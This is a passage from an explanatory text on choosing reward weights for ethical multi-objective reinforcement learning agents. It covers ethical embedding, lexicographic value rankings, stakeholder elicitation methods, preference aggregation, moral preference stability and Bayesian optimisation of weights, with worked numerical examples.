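Residents might want D anyway, because any single draw gives them one of the three lopsided policies. The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection to Harsanyi in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them. Yet if the two outcomes are equally good for society, the toss has the same expected utility as either one.

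The theorem also leaves the weights open. It supports adding up the terms, but weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 satisfy it just as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Harsanyi derived a scale for each person's utility from their attitudes to risk, but equity has no attitude to risk, so the designer has to supply its scale.

Expected utility theory rules out strict priorities between values. If equity always came first, no gain in sustainability could justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly less equity. Yet the best-developed method for calculating ethical weights aims for this kind of priority. It uses the weighted sum as a training tool, not as a theory of what is right.

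### The price of misbehaving

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call their method ethical embedding. The simplest version has two reward terms, one for the agent's task and one for ethics. The designer first finds the policies with the highest ethical value and, among those, the one with the highest task value. This policy comes first in the lexicographic order, a strict ranking in which a lower-ranked goal counts only between options that tie on every higher one. The designer then sets the task weight to 1 and works out how heavy the ethical term must be for this policy to earn the largest total:

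ethical weight = the largest value of (task value gained ÷ ethical value lost) + a small margin

The comparison covers every policy that falls short ethically, starting from every state. Each ratio is the weight at which such a policy would earn the same total reward as an ethical one, so the chosen weight has to exceed the highest ratio. Designers who set weights by hand usually don't have this threshold.

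In the civility game, rubbish blocks an agent's way to work. Three policies lie on the convex hull, so each is best for some choice of weights. The uncivil agent throws the rubbish aside without regard for the other agent. The rule-following agent avoids hitting anyone but earns less praise than it could, and the civil agent takes the rubbish to the bin.

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Total at weight 6 | Total at weight 7.1 |
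|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 4.67 | −0.50 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| Rule-following | 1.43 | 0.12 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Civil | 0.59 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 2.29 |

Switching from the civil policy to the uncivil one gains 4.08 on the task and loses 0.74 on ethics, a ratio of about 5.5. Switching to the rule-following policy gains only 0.84 but loses only 0.12, a ratio of 7. The ethical weight must therefore exceed 7, the ratio for the milder lapse, for the civil policy to score highest. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1, and an agent using Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, settled on the civil policy within 1,500 episodes. One passage of their paper prints the weight as 0.71, at which the uncivil policy would easily score highest. This must be a misprint, and readers can catch it because the weight is explicit and can be checked against the table.

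The proof that a suitable weight exists requires a finite number of states and actions. There are then finitely many fixed rules for choosing an action in each state, so one of the ratios of task gain to ethical loss must be the largest. Without that limit, the ratios might have no maximum. Suppose a car can exceed the speed limit by any amount, however small. One excess gains 0.1 on the task and loses 0.01 on ethics, a ratio of 10. A smaller excess gains 0.01 and loses 0.0001, a ratio of 100. If the ratio keeps growing without limit as the excess shrinks, no finite weight is large enough to prevent all speeding. Even in a finite problem, the formula accounts only for the rewards in the model, so a larger task reward added later could make the weight too small.

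### Ranking several values

Most designers have more than one principle to protect. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to handle several. The designer supplies a complete ranking of the values, including the agent's own task, which is called "achievement" and may not come first.

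The calculation has three steps. The first finds every policy that is best for at least one set of positive weights, which is the relevant part of the convex hull. The algorithm resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with the Bellman equation, except that it keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number. The second step sorts these policies in lexicographic order and takes the first. The third step looks for small weights under which the chosen policy beats every other policy on the list by a small margin. All the weights must be positive, and achievement keeps a weight of 1. These conditions are linear inequalities, so linear programming can solve them.

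Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any ranking of values in any finite problem. With two values, the ratio formula gives the weight. With three, the designer first finds weights that put the two lower values in the right order, combines them into one term, and then applies the two-value formula to the top value and the combined term. Repeating this handles any number of values. The policy that comes first lexicographically therefore always lies on the convex hull, unlike D. The earlier version had to assume that some policy could obey every norm and earn all the available praise. This version doesn't need that assumption, because some policy always comes first lexicographically.

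The paper's worked example has one state and four actions, each scored on three values. The third value ranks highest, then the first, then the second. The last three columns show each action's total under different weights.

| Action | Scores | Weights 10, 1, 100 | Weights 3, 1, 4 | Weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 | 15 |
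| 4 | (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 | 10 |

Actions 2 and 3 tie at 8 on the top-ranked value. Action 3 wins because it scores 4 on the next value, while action 2 scores 1. The paper gives the first two sets of weights, and both select action 3.

Equal weights, added here for comparison, also select action 3. It would still win if the top-ranked value had a weight of 0.23 and the others had 1. A calculated weight therefore measures how much weight a value needs to keep the best policy ahead of its rivals, not how important the value is. Here the best action does well on every value, so little weight is needed. The choice of weights would matter more if action 3 became unavailable. The ranking would then require action 2, which the weights 3, 1 and 4 would select. Equal weights would select action 4, which scores only 2 on the top-ranked value.

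### The car that avoids both pedestrians and bumps

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that ranks safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. The car drives across a small grid where two pedestrians walk partly at random. It gains 14 achievement points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. It loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy square.

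The hull contained 14 policies. One of them reached the destination without hitting anyone or touching a bump, and scored 6 on achievement and 0 on the other two values. A car optimised only for achievement scored 10 on it, but −20 and −7.5 on the other two. The calculation returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a car trained with these weights by Q-learning learned the policy that avoided people and bumps.

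Safety ranks first but has the smallest weight. In the combined reward, hitting a pedestrian subtracts 5.5 points and driving over a bump subtracts 7.5. If a blocked lane forced the car to choose between hitting one pedestrian and driving over one bump, hitting the pedestrian would earn the higher reward. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the modelled streets, where the car can always avoid both.

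These weights are also not the smallest in any clear sense. The linear program minimises the weighted total of the chosen policy, which scores 0 on comfort and safety, so the total is 6 whatever weights those two values have. A safety weight of 55 would have been an equally good solution, and it would have handled the blocked lane correctly. A designer who wanted the priority to hold in unforeseen situations could add a condition that the penalty for one pedestrian must always exceed the penalty for many bumps.

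Even so, *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to keep weights small. Incentives can be costly to provide, a smaller intervention changes the original system less, and very large rewards can destabilise neural network training, so that agents ignore their own tasks.

### Optimal policies and learned ones

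The proofs apply only to the policy with the highest expected total reward. An agent that hasn't learned that policy can break the rules even if the designer calculated the weights correctly.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man as an example. Pac-Man can earn 200 extra points by eating a ghost, but the rules, written in a formal logic, require benevolence. Under these rules, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. A theorem prover checks each action against the rules, and the agent receives a penalty for each breach.

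Neufeld trained one agent on a weighted sum of game points and penalties, and another to put compliance strictly first. The two agents learned the same policy and got identical results over 1,000 test games. An ordinary agent ate an average of 0.851 ghosts per game, while both ethical agents ate 0.142. When a supervisor also blocked forbidden actions during play, the figure fell to 0.001, so nearly all of the remaining breaches were avoidable. They were probably due to incomplete learning rather than too small a weight, because the agent that put compliance strictly first committed just as many.

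Blocking actions alone wasn't enough either. An ordinary agent with the supervisor ate no ghosts but won only 46.6% of its games, down from 68.5% without it. The ethical agents with the supervisor won 86.3%, because they had learned to take the rules into account when planning.

Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are the most compliant, so choosing it arbitrarily isn't a problem when the ethical term is considered alone. But in a weighted sum, a designer who halves the penalty has to double the weight to keep the same guarantee.

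### Computing time and larger worlds

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed the calculation in a grid world to which they could add values. With seven positions along each dimension, it took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, almost 12 minutes for six, and 4.8 hours for seven, which produced 823,543 states. The time rose exponentially with the number of values, though part of the increase came from the number of states, which each new value multiplied by seven. Most configurations with more than seven values took over ten hours.

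Computing the convex hull takes almost all of that time. With seven values, sorting the policies and finding the weights took about a hundredth of a second. A designer who changes the ranking can therefore reuse the hull and get new weights almost immediately, but the agent must then train again.

The problem is harder when several agents learn together, because the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The multi-agent method that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published in 2023 has a proof, but according to Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, its test had only two agents on a 3-by-4 grid. The 2025 version drops the proof to handle larger worlds.

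The search starts by training the agents with an ethical weight that is certainly high enough for the ethical terms to prevail, 10 in the test, and keeps the resulting behaviour as a reference. It then trains them with a weight of 0 and calculates, for each agent, the weight at which the two behaviours would earn the same total reward. It takes the highest of these weights, adds a small margin and trains the agents again. If the agents now match the reference behaviour, the search stops. Otherwise it repeats the comparison with a higher weight.

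In the test, five agents gathered apples to survive on a 16-by-32 grid. Two were efficient gatherers, and the other three often lost the apples they tried to pick. A donation box let agents with enough apples help the rest. With no ethical weight, at least one agent died in every simulation. One efficient agent scored −125.33 on its own goal and −0.28 on ethics, compared with −164.65 and 15.33 under the reference weight. Behaving ethically therefore lowered its own-goal score by 39.32 points and raised its ethics score by 15.61, a ratio of about 2.5. No other agent needed a higher weight, so the next attempt used 2.6.

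That attempt succeeded. In 1,000 simulations, everyone survived and no agent acted unethically. The efficient agent had about the same ethical score as with a weight of 10, and it scored better on its own goal, at −138.02. This is some evidence for looking for the smallest weight instead of choosing a huge one. However, the result comes from one game with one moral value, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the same success elsewhere.

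### A weight for one model

The main criticism of calculated weights is that each one applies only as widely as the model used to calculate it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) applied the two-term calculation to a simulated robot that delivers packages across a bridge. The robot can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and people who fall drown unless it rescues them. The ethical term subtracts 1 for a push and adds 1 for a rescue.

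The smallest sufficient weight was 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, and 3.56 when the calculation covered every state. The higher figure comes from a single situation, in which the robot is about to deliver its package and collect its reward but has to turn back to rescue someone. A weight of 0.53 guarantees good behaviour from the usual starting state, but the guarantee would no longer apply if something the model left out put the robot near its destination when someone needed rescuing.

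Trained with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum for all states, the robot delivered every package in 1,000 test episodes, pushed nobody and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes that called for one. Dargasz's own design, which reasons from explicit duties and puts rescue first, pushed someone in 44 of its 1,000 episodes. The weighted robot had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

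The robot had learned this from one map, however. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in from the shore to a bridge, a robot trained on the old map rescued people in only 61 of the 791 episodes where they needed it. The weight calculated for the new map was 2.2, up from 1.95, and a new robot trained with it made all 817 rescues required in its test. In a separate change, Dargasz moved a person from one bridge, which they were blocking, to the other. The old robot pushed people off in 195 of 1,000 episodes, and the calculated weight rose from 1.95 to 2.49.

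The robots' old policies also contributed to these failures. The robots had been trained to go where people fell in on the old map, so they would go to the wrong places on a new one whatever their reward had been. Dargasz's design had the same trouble on the first changed map, making 99 rescues where 396 were needed, until Dargasz retrained the part responsible for rescues. A cleaner test would train a new robot on the new map with the old weight. The higher figures do show that the old weight was no longer proven to be high enough.

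Recalculating isn't always possible either. On a 9-by-9 map with three bridges and four people, the calculation exceeded Dargasz's two-hour limit. The map is small, but the model needs a separate state for each arrangement of the robot and the people. If all five could stand on any square, there would be about 3.5 billion arrangements.

The battery controller would be vulnerable in the same way. Suppose the residents rank sustainability first, which makes C the best of the four policies, and the designers give equity and autonomy a weight of 1 each. C beats the other three policies once the weight on sustainability exceeds 1.25. Now suppose that better solar panels make a new policy possible, which scores 0.9 on equity, 0.4 on autonomy and 0.89 on sustainability. C is still the most sustainable by 0.01, but sustainability would need a weight above 50 for C to win. A controller retrained with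 the old weight would choose the new policy and violate the residents' ranking. Many residents would probably be glad, since they would gain 0.5 on equity and lose only 0.01 on sustainability.

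## Asking stakeholders for the weights

Weights show how much of one principle people would give up for another, which a ranking doesn't. Many researchers think the weights should come from the people the system affects. Finding out people's weights, by asking them or observing their choices, is called elicitation.

An engineer can measure how much a policy cuts emissions, but deciding how much equity the cut is worth is a moral judgement. Engineers have no special skill at making it, and it is the residents who will live with the result. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) warns that when rewards have no common measure, fixing them in advance can amount to "a sort of algorithmic dictatorship".

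Expert committees don't necessarily do better. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm finds the swaps. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that committees often set the algorithm's weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. Freedman and colleagues still want AI researchers closely involved, because researchers are better placed to work out what a given set of weights will do.

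### Questions about importance

The quickest method is direct rating. A resident divides 100 points among the principles, for example 50 to equity, 30 to autonomy and 20 to sustainability, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the resident does this without being told how much equity or sustainability is at stake.

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the confusion this can cause. A driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability must choose between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the slower, cleaner motorway. This choice is rational because the motorway's 0.3 loss on efficiency,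 even when doubled, is smaller than its 0.8 gain on sustainability. But anyone who heard "efficiency matters twice as much" would probably have predicted that the driver would take the city route.

In swing weighting, residents compare improvements of a stated size. The interviewer describes an imaginary policy with the worst available score on every principle and asks which principle the resident would raise to its best score first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the resident rates the others against it. Across the four battery policies, scores on every principle range from 0.4 to 0.9, so the weights are proportional to the points. A resident who gives 100 points to the improvement in equity, 60 to autonomy and 40 to sustainability has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

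Suppose new solar panels put sustainability between 0.8 and 0.9 under every policy. The swing is now a fifth as large, so a resident with the same values should give it 8 points instead of 40. Dividing each principle's points by its swing gives 200, 120 and 80, which normalize to the same weights as before, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With direct rating, the designer can't tell whether the resident had the old or the new range in mind.

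The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, compares principles two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Say that a resident rates equity 2 against autonomy, autonomy 2 against sustainability, and equity 3 against sustainability. For each principle, the analyst multiplies its ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and takes the cube root:

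equity: ∛(1 × 2 × 3) ≈ 1.82

autonomy: ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1

sustainability: ∛(⅓ × ½ × 1) ≈ 0.55

Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The resident's answers are slightly inconsistent, because 2 × 2 is 4, not 3. The method measures this inconsistency, and the usual advice is to ask again if it is large. This check is useful, but the questions are still about importance in the abstract, so they share the weakness of direct rating.

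### Working backwards from choices

In *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Guo (2024) avoid asking for numbers, arguing that non-experts find scores vague and hard to use. Their system shows a person two policies, asks which is better or whether they are equally good, and works out the trade-off from the answers.

The clearest answers are ties. Suppose a resident is indifferent between A and B, and also between A and C. Setting the weighted totals equal gives two equations:

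0.9w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0.4w₁ + 0.9w₂ + 0.4w₃

0.9w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 0.9w₃

The second equation simplifies to w₃ = 1.25w₁, and putting that into the first gives w₂ = 1.25w₁. Because the weights add up to 1, the resident's two answers fix them at about 0.286 for equity, 0.357 for autonomy and 0.357 for sustainability, even though the resident never mentioned a number.

The designer can test whether a weighted sum suits this resident by also asking which of A, B, C and D is best. At these weights, A, B and C each total about 0.579 and D totals 0.564. If the resident picks D, no linear weights fit all the answers, so a weighted sum is the wrong model for this person.

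Most answers are preferences, not ties, and each one only narrows the range. A resident who picks A from the four policies might have weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, or might weight all three principles equally. People also make mistakes. Researchers usually allow for both with the Bradley-Terry model, which economists know as a form of logit model. If T stands for a policy's weighted total, then

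probability of choosing A over B = exp(sT_A) / (exp(sT_A) + exp(sT_B))

where exp is the exponential function and s says how consistent the person is. With s at 0, every answer is a coin toss, and with a very large s, the person almost always picks the policy with the higher total. At the designers' weights, A totals 0.67 and B totals 0.55. The model then predicts that the resident would choose A 53% of the time if s is 1 and 77% if s is 10. The analyst looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most likely.

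Li and Guo found that asking stakeholders to compare policies at the very start of training was ineffective, because the early policies were so poor that the comparisons could mislead people. Their system trains a reasonable set of policies before it starts asking. It chooses each pair using a statistical model of the answers so far. Some researchers use Gaussian processes for this.

### MORAL

An interviewer can stop once the remaining uncertainty about the weights no longer matters, but has to track that uncertainty to know when. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer.

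The battery shows how an update works. Suppose a resident's weights for equity, autonomy and sustainability are equally likely to be (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the resident chooses A over B. With s at 10, people with these weights would make that choice 90%, 14% and 65% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three sets become 53%, 8% and 38%, and the average weights become about 0.41, 0.23 and 0.35. Asking about A and C next would help distinguish between the two more likely sets.

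MORAL does the same with a continuous range of weights. It first learns a reward term from each expert's demonstrations. It then trains a policy on the average of its current distribution over weights, shows a person two recordings of the policy's behaviour and asks which they prefer. It updates the distribution with the answer and trains again. It looks for pairs where either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights.

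In one test, six people are lost on a small grid, and an agent can either escort them out or stand by a fire extinguisher. A program answered the questions, preferring whichever recording saved more people and counting firefighting only to break ties. After 25 answers, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on firefighting. Ten answers were enough for it to save everyone consistently, though it spent less time on the fire. An agent trained with an earlier method, which learns a single reward from comparisons, saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 on firefighting after 1,000 answers. The comparison favors MORAL because it also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing and a ready-made firefighting reward, while the earlier method had to learn the goals as well as how to trade them off.

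In a larger test, an agent delivered packages, helped people and cleaned tiles, and the answers favoured a different mix of the three tasks in each run. With 25 answers per run, most policies came close to the requested mix. Choosing the questions carefully mattered, since 50 random questions gave worse results than 25 random ones.

The test world also contained vases, which both sets of demonstrations avoided breaking. Peschl and colleagues trained an agent on these two reward terms alone and had the answering program always prefer the recording with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. People who choose weights can only rebalance the terms they are given, so they can't get something that every term discourages. This protects against malicious answers, but it would equally prevent residents from getting something reasonable that the designers had left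 out.

Programs gave all the answers in these experiments, but Peschl and colleagues tested unreliable answers by replacing some with random ones. The mismatch with the requested mix rose sharply when 10% were random and more slowly after that. Even with 30% random answers, well-chosen questions did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

### Reading weights from behaviour

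Another way to learn someone's weights is to watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a record of behaviour, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use it to recover weights. Their system first learns a reward term for each value from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then looks for the weights under which the best policy would match the agent's behaviour.

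They tested it on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In a firefighting scenario, where agents balanced professional caution against saving lives no matter what, the estimates were almost exact. For example, the estimates were 0.401 and 0.601 for true weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

On a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments, the agents chose routes according to fuel use, comfort and travel time. One agent had weights of 0 for fuel use, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for travel time. The system estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimate reproduced the agent's routes perfectly, even though it gave weight to fuel use, which the agent ignored. Fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on most roads, so many different weights lead to the same choices.

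The error did show up when the researchers compared random pairs of trips, including poor ones the agent would never have taken. The estimated weights ranked 5% of these pairs incorrectly. If the city introduced a fast road that used a lot of fuel, the estimated weights could select a different route from the one the agent would choose. A designer who wants to know the weights, and not just copy the behaviour, needs to observe choices where the principles favour different options.

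The method also assumes that people's behaviour follows from their values, with other considerations only breaking ties. But a resident who runs the washing machine at the evening peak may care a great deal about sustainability and be at work during the day.

### Weights for kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often as something to consider, with 80 mentions, though the researchers had used it as their example. Health-related behaviour had 53 mentions and general health 44. Having dependents came fourth with only 18, so the researchers kept the top three.

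They then described eight imaginary patients, one for each combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day), and health (skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem). A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94.0% of comparisons, and a similar patient with cancer in remission won 76.8%. The old, healthy, light drinker won 56.1%, and the young, heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 43.5%. The researchers used these choices to calculate a weight for each type of patient.

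In simulations, the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the patients. But using weights did make a significant difference compared with having no priorities, mainly to patient-donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Their chances of a match rose or fell sharply depending on their weight.

Precise weights can matter more than they did in Freedman and colleagues' study, which used them only to choose between plans that produced the largest possible number of transplants. A plan that saved two patients always beat a plan that saved one, whatever the patients' weights. Nobody in the survey had voted on that strict priority. In the battery example, by contrast, the weights decide everything. Freedman and colleagues also present their study as a proof of concept, and say that a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policymakers and its own participants.

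### Combining different people's weights

Stakeholders disagree about the weights, but the neighbourhood has only one battery. Suppose the neighbourhood contains three groups of equal size. Their weights for equity, autonomy and sustainability, in that order, are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the equity group, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the autonomy group and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for the sustainability group. The table shows what each policy is worth to each group.

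| Policy | Equity group | Autonomy group | Sustainability group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The obvious compromise is to average the groups' weights, which gives each principle a third and selects A, the equity group's favourite. The autonomy group gets 0.52 instead of the 0.70 it would get under B, and the sustainability group gets 0.56 instead of the 0.70 it would get under C. Averaging treats the groups identically, but it selects A because A has the highest total score across the three principles. Designers who care most about the worst-off group would choose D, which gives every group at least 0.54. But no average of the groups' weights can select D, because no linear weights can.

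Voting can give a different result from averaging the weights, depending on how the vote is run. If each group votes for its favourite, A, B and C tie. If the residents vote on one pair of policies at a time, A beats each of the others by two groups to one. If the autonomy group instead makes up 40% of residents, the equity group 35% and the sustainability group 25%, B gets the most first-choice votes and wins an ordinary election. A still wins on average weights, by 0.60 to 0.58, and would beat B by 60% to 40% in a direct vote.

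Averaging also rewards exaggeration. With equal groups again, the autonomy group could claim to care only about autonomy by reporting weights of (0, 1, 0). The average would become about (0.27, 0.47, 0.27), which selects B and raises the group's true value from 0.52 to 0.70. Many systems assume that people are honest. Korecki and colleagues point out that their voters have no reason to lie because they choose between only two options, but that a third option would give them one.

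Korecki and colleagues simulated drivers voting at a junction of two one-way roads. Every five seconds, the traffic-light controller polls the approaching drivers, who want either fewer stops or shorter waits for everyone. Majority voting gives all the weight to the more popular goal, while proportional voting gives each goal a weight equal to its share of the vote. They ran each version 100 times at six levels of traffic. Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four levels and equally well at one. At the sixth, the busiest balanced level, it produced fewer stops but longer waits.

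Both versions avoided the failure of a controller trained only to reduce stops. That controller never changed the lights, so the cars on one road never stopped and those on the other waited forever. A controller trained on a fixed, equally weighted sum of the two goals similarly had almost no stops and very long waits. The voting controllers also learned each goal separately and put the predictions on a common scale before weighting them, so voting isn't the only reason for the improvement.

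Live polls suit drivers already at the junction but are impractical for most decisions. *Statistical foundations of virtual democracy* (2019) discusses a food charity where donors, recipients, volunteers and employees all have a stake in who receives each donation. They can't all vote on every donation. In virtual democracy, each person trains a model of their own preferences, and the model's predictions count as their votes.

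The WeBuildAI project applied this idea to a service that transports donated food and must balance equity against efficiency. Its data came from 3 employees, 6 donors, 8 recipients and 6 volunteers. According to *WeBuildAI: Participatory Framework for Algorithmic Governance*, the participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part made the procedure fairer. Confidence is weaker evidence than accuracy, since people can be satisfied with a model that would vote differently from them in a case they haven't seen. But it still matters if the aim is a decision process that people accept.

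A designer could keep stakeholders' weights separate instead of combining them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that groups people with similar preferences into clusters and learns separate weights and a separate policy for each cluster. The algorithm has been tested only in artificial environments. Separate policies would work well for thermostats, since each household can have its own, but a shared battery still needs a single decision.

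In *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei present a framework that learns a reward function for each stakeholder and tries several compromise rules drawn from fields such as game theory and welfare economics. It then picks the rule that scores best on measures the user has chosen. In two case studies, the framework beat systems that only predict outcomes on several measures. But someone still has to choose the weights for those measures.

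### Asking the same question twice

All of these methods assume that people have fairly steady preferences to report. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people the same questions repeatedly about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its two studies had 30 and 82 participants, who took part in up to ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

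The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more common choice. In the second study, stability was at least 99% for three questions on which nearly everyone agreed and between 85.8% and 87.9% for three controversial questions. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial questions about 10–18% of the time, and this rate varied widely between individuals.

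These figures make people look more consistent than they are, because someone who tossed a coin every time would still score slightly above 50%. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, two answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time. Input errors can't explain much of this, because when the second study asked people to confirm each choice, they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases.

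Defenders of elicitation can reply that the Bradley-Terry model predicts some instability. With s at 10, a resident whose weights stayed at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) would choose B over A about 86% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more on questions they considered difficult, which is consistent with the model. Inconsistent answers can also be informative, because a resident who picks A and B equally often is telling the designer that the two are about equally good. Such ties determined the weights in the earlier calculation.

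Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and found that models from different sessions made significantly different predictions. This suggests that people sometimes changed how they decided, rather than just making random errors around a fixed set of weights. Some psychologists think people often construct a preference when they are asked for it, in which case there may be no exact weight to discover.

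The practical remedy is to ask people more than once. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing judgements. Averaging over many people should also help. Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of individuals, and a group's average can stay steady while its members change their answers in different directions. Neither remedy helps if the wording of the question biases everyone's answers in the same direction. Two weeks is also too short to reveal a lasting change in what people want.

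### Options and people left out

*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. Better questioning can't answer this objection. A parent can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to ask for better schools. The battery's residents could likewise compare A, B, C and D without being able to say that they want a second battery, or that the landlord should insulate the flats. Freedman and colleagues' first survey was more open, since people could name any characteristic, but it still rested on the assumption that the task was to rank patients.

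Some of the people affected can't answer a survey. Much of the benefit of sustainability goes to people outside the neighbourhood or not yet born. If the designers survey only the current residents, the weight on sustainability will depend on how much those residents care about everyone else. The designers could add a fourth seat for future residents, equal to the other three, and give it weights of (0, 0, 1). The average would become (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and the battery would switch from policy A to policy C.

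## Searching for weights with Bayesian optimisation

Designers can often recognise good behaviour without knowing which weights would produce it. They can search for those weights with Bayesian optimisation, a more systematic version of the water-reservoir engineer's trial and error. The method is meant for trials that take a lot of time or money, and it fits a model to the results so far to choose the next trial. Engineers already use it widely. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned controllers or robots this way on real hardware.

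### The search loop

To use the method on the battery, the designers need an outer measure, which is a score for the finished controller that is separate from the reward it trained on. The search then goes as follows:

1. Pick a few sets of weights, spread widely over the possible combinations.
2. Train a controller with each set and score its behaviour on the outer measure.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score for untried weights and shows how uncertain each prediction is.
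4. Use the model to choose the next weights, train a controller with them, score it and update the model.
5. Repeat the last step until the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

Stenger and colleagues suggest starting with about four more trials than there are quantities to tune. The battery has three weights, but they add up to one, so only two can vary freely and six trials would be a reasonable start. At the end, the designers should pick the tried weights with the best predicted score rather than the best recorded score, because training involves chance and a single run can score well by luck.

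The alternative is to try every combination on a grid. With three weights in steps of 0.05, there are 231 combinations, which would take about 58 days at six hours of training each. If 30 well-chosen trials were enough, the search would take 7.5 days. With ten principles, the same grid has about 10 million combinations. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as best suited to problems with fewer than 20 quantities to tune and up to a few hundred trials.

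### Predicting the score of untried weights

The usual statistical model is a Gaussian process. Designers treat the score at every possible set of weights as unknown and assume that any group of these scores follows a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly two scores are correlated. In most kernels, the correlation is high for similar weights and fades as the weights move apart, so a trial provides a lot of information about nearby weights and little about distant ones.

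Suppose that before any trials, the designers expect a score of 0.55 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The first trial scores 0.62, and chance plays no part in the result. For other weights whose score has a correlation of r with the first, the model now predicts

mean = 0.55 + r × (0.62 − 0.55)

standard deviation = 0.10 × √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8, the mean rises to about 0.61 and the standard deviation falls to 0.06. With a correlation of 0.2, the mean is 0.56 and the standard deviation is still 0.098. Each further trial updates the predictions similarly, using all the results so far.

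The designers also need a rule for choosing the next trial, called an acquisition function. The most common is expected improvement, which Jonas Močkus proposed in the 1970s. It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a worse result as zero. If b is the best score, μ the candidate's predicted mean and σ its standard deviation, then

expected improvement = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

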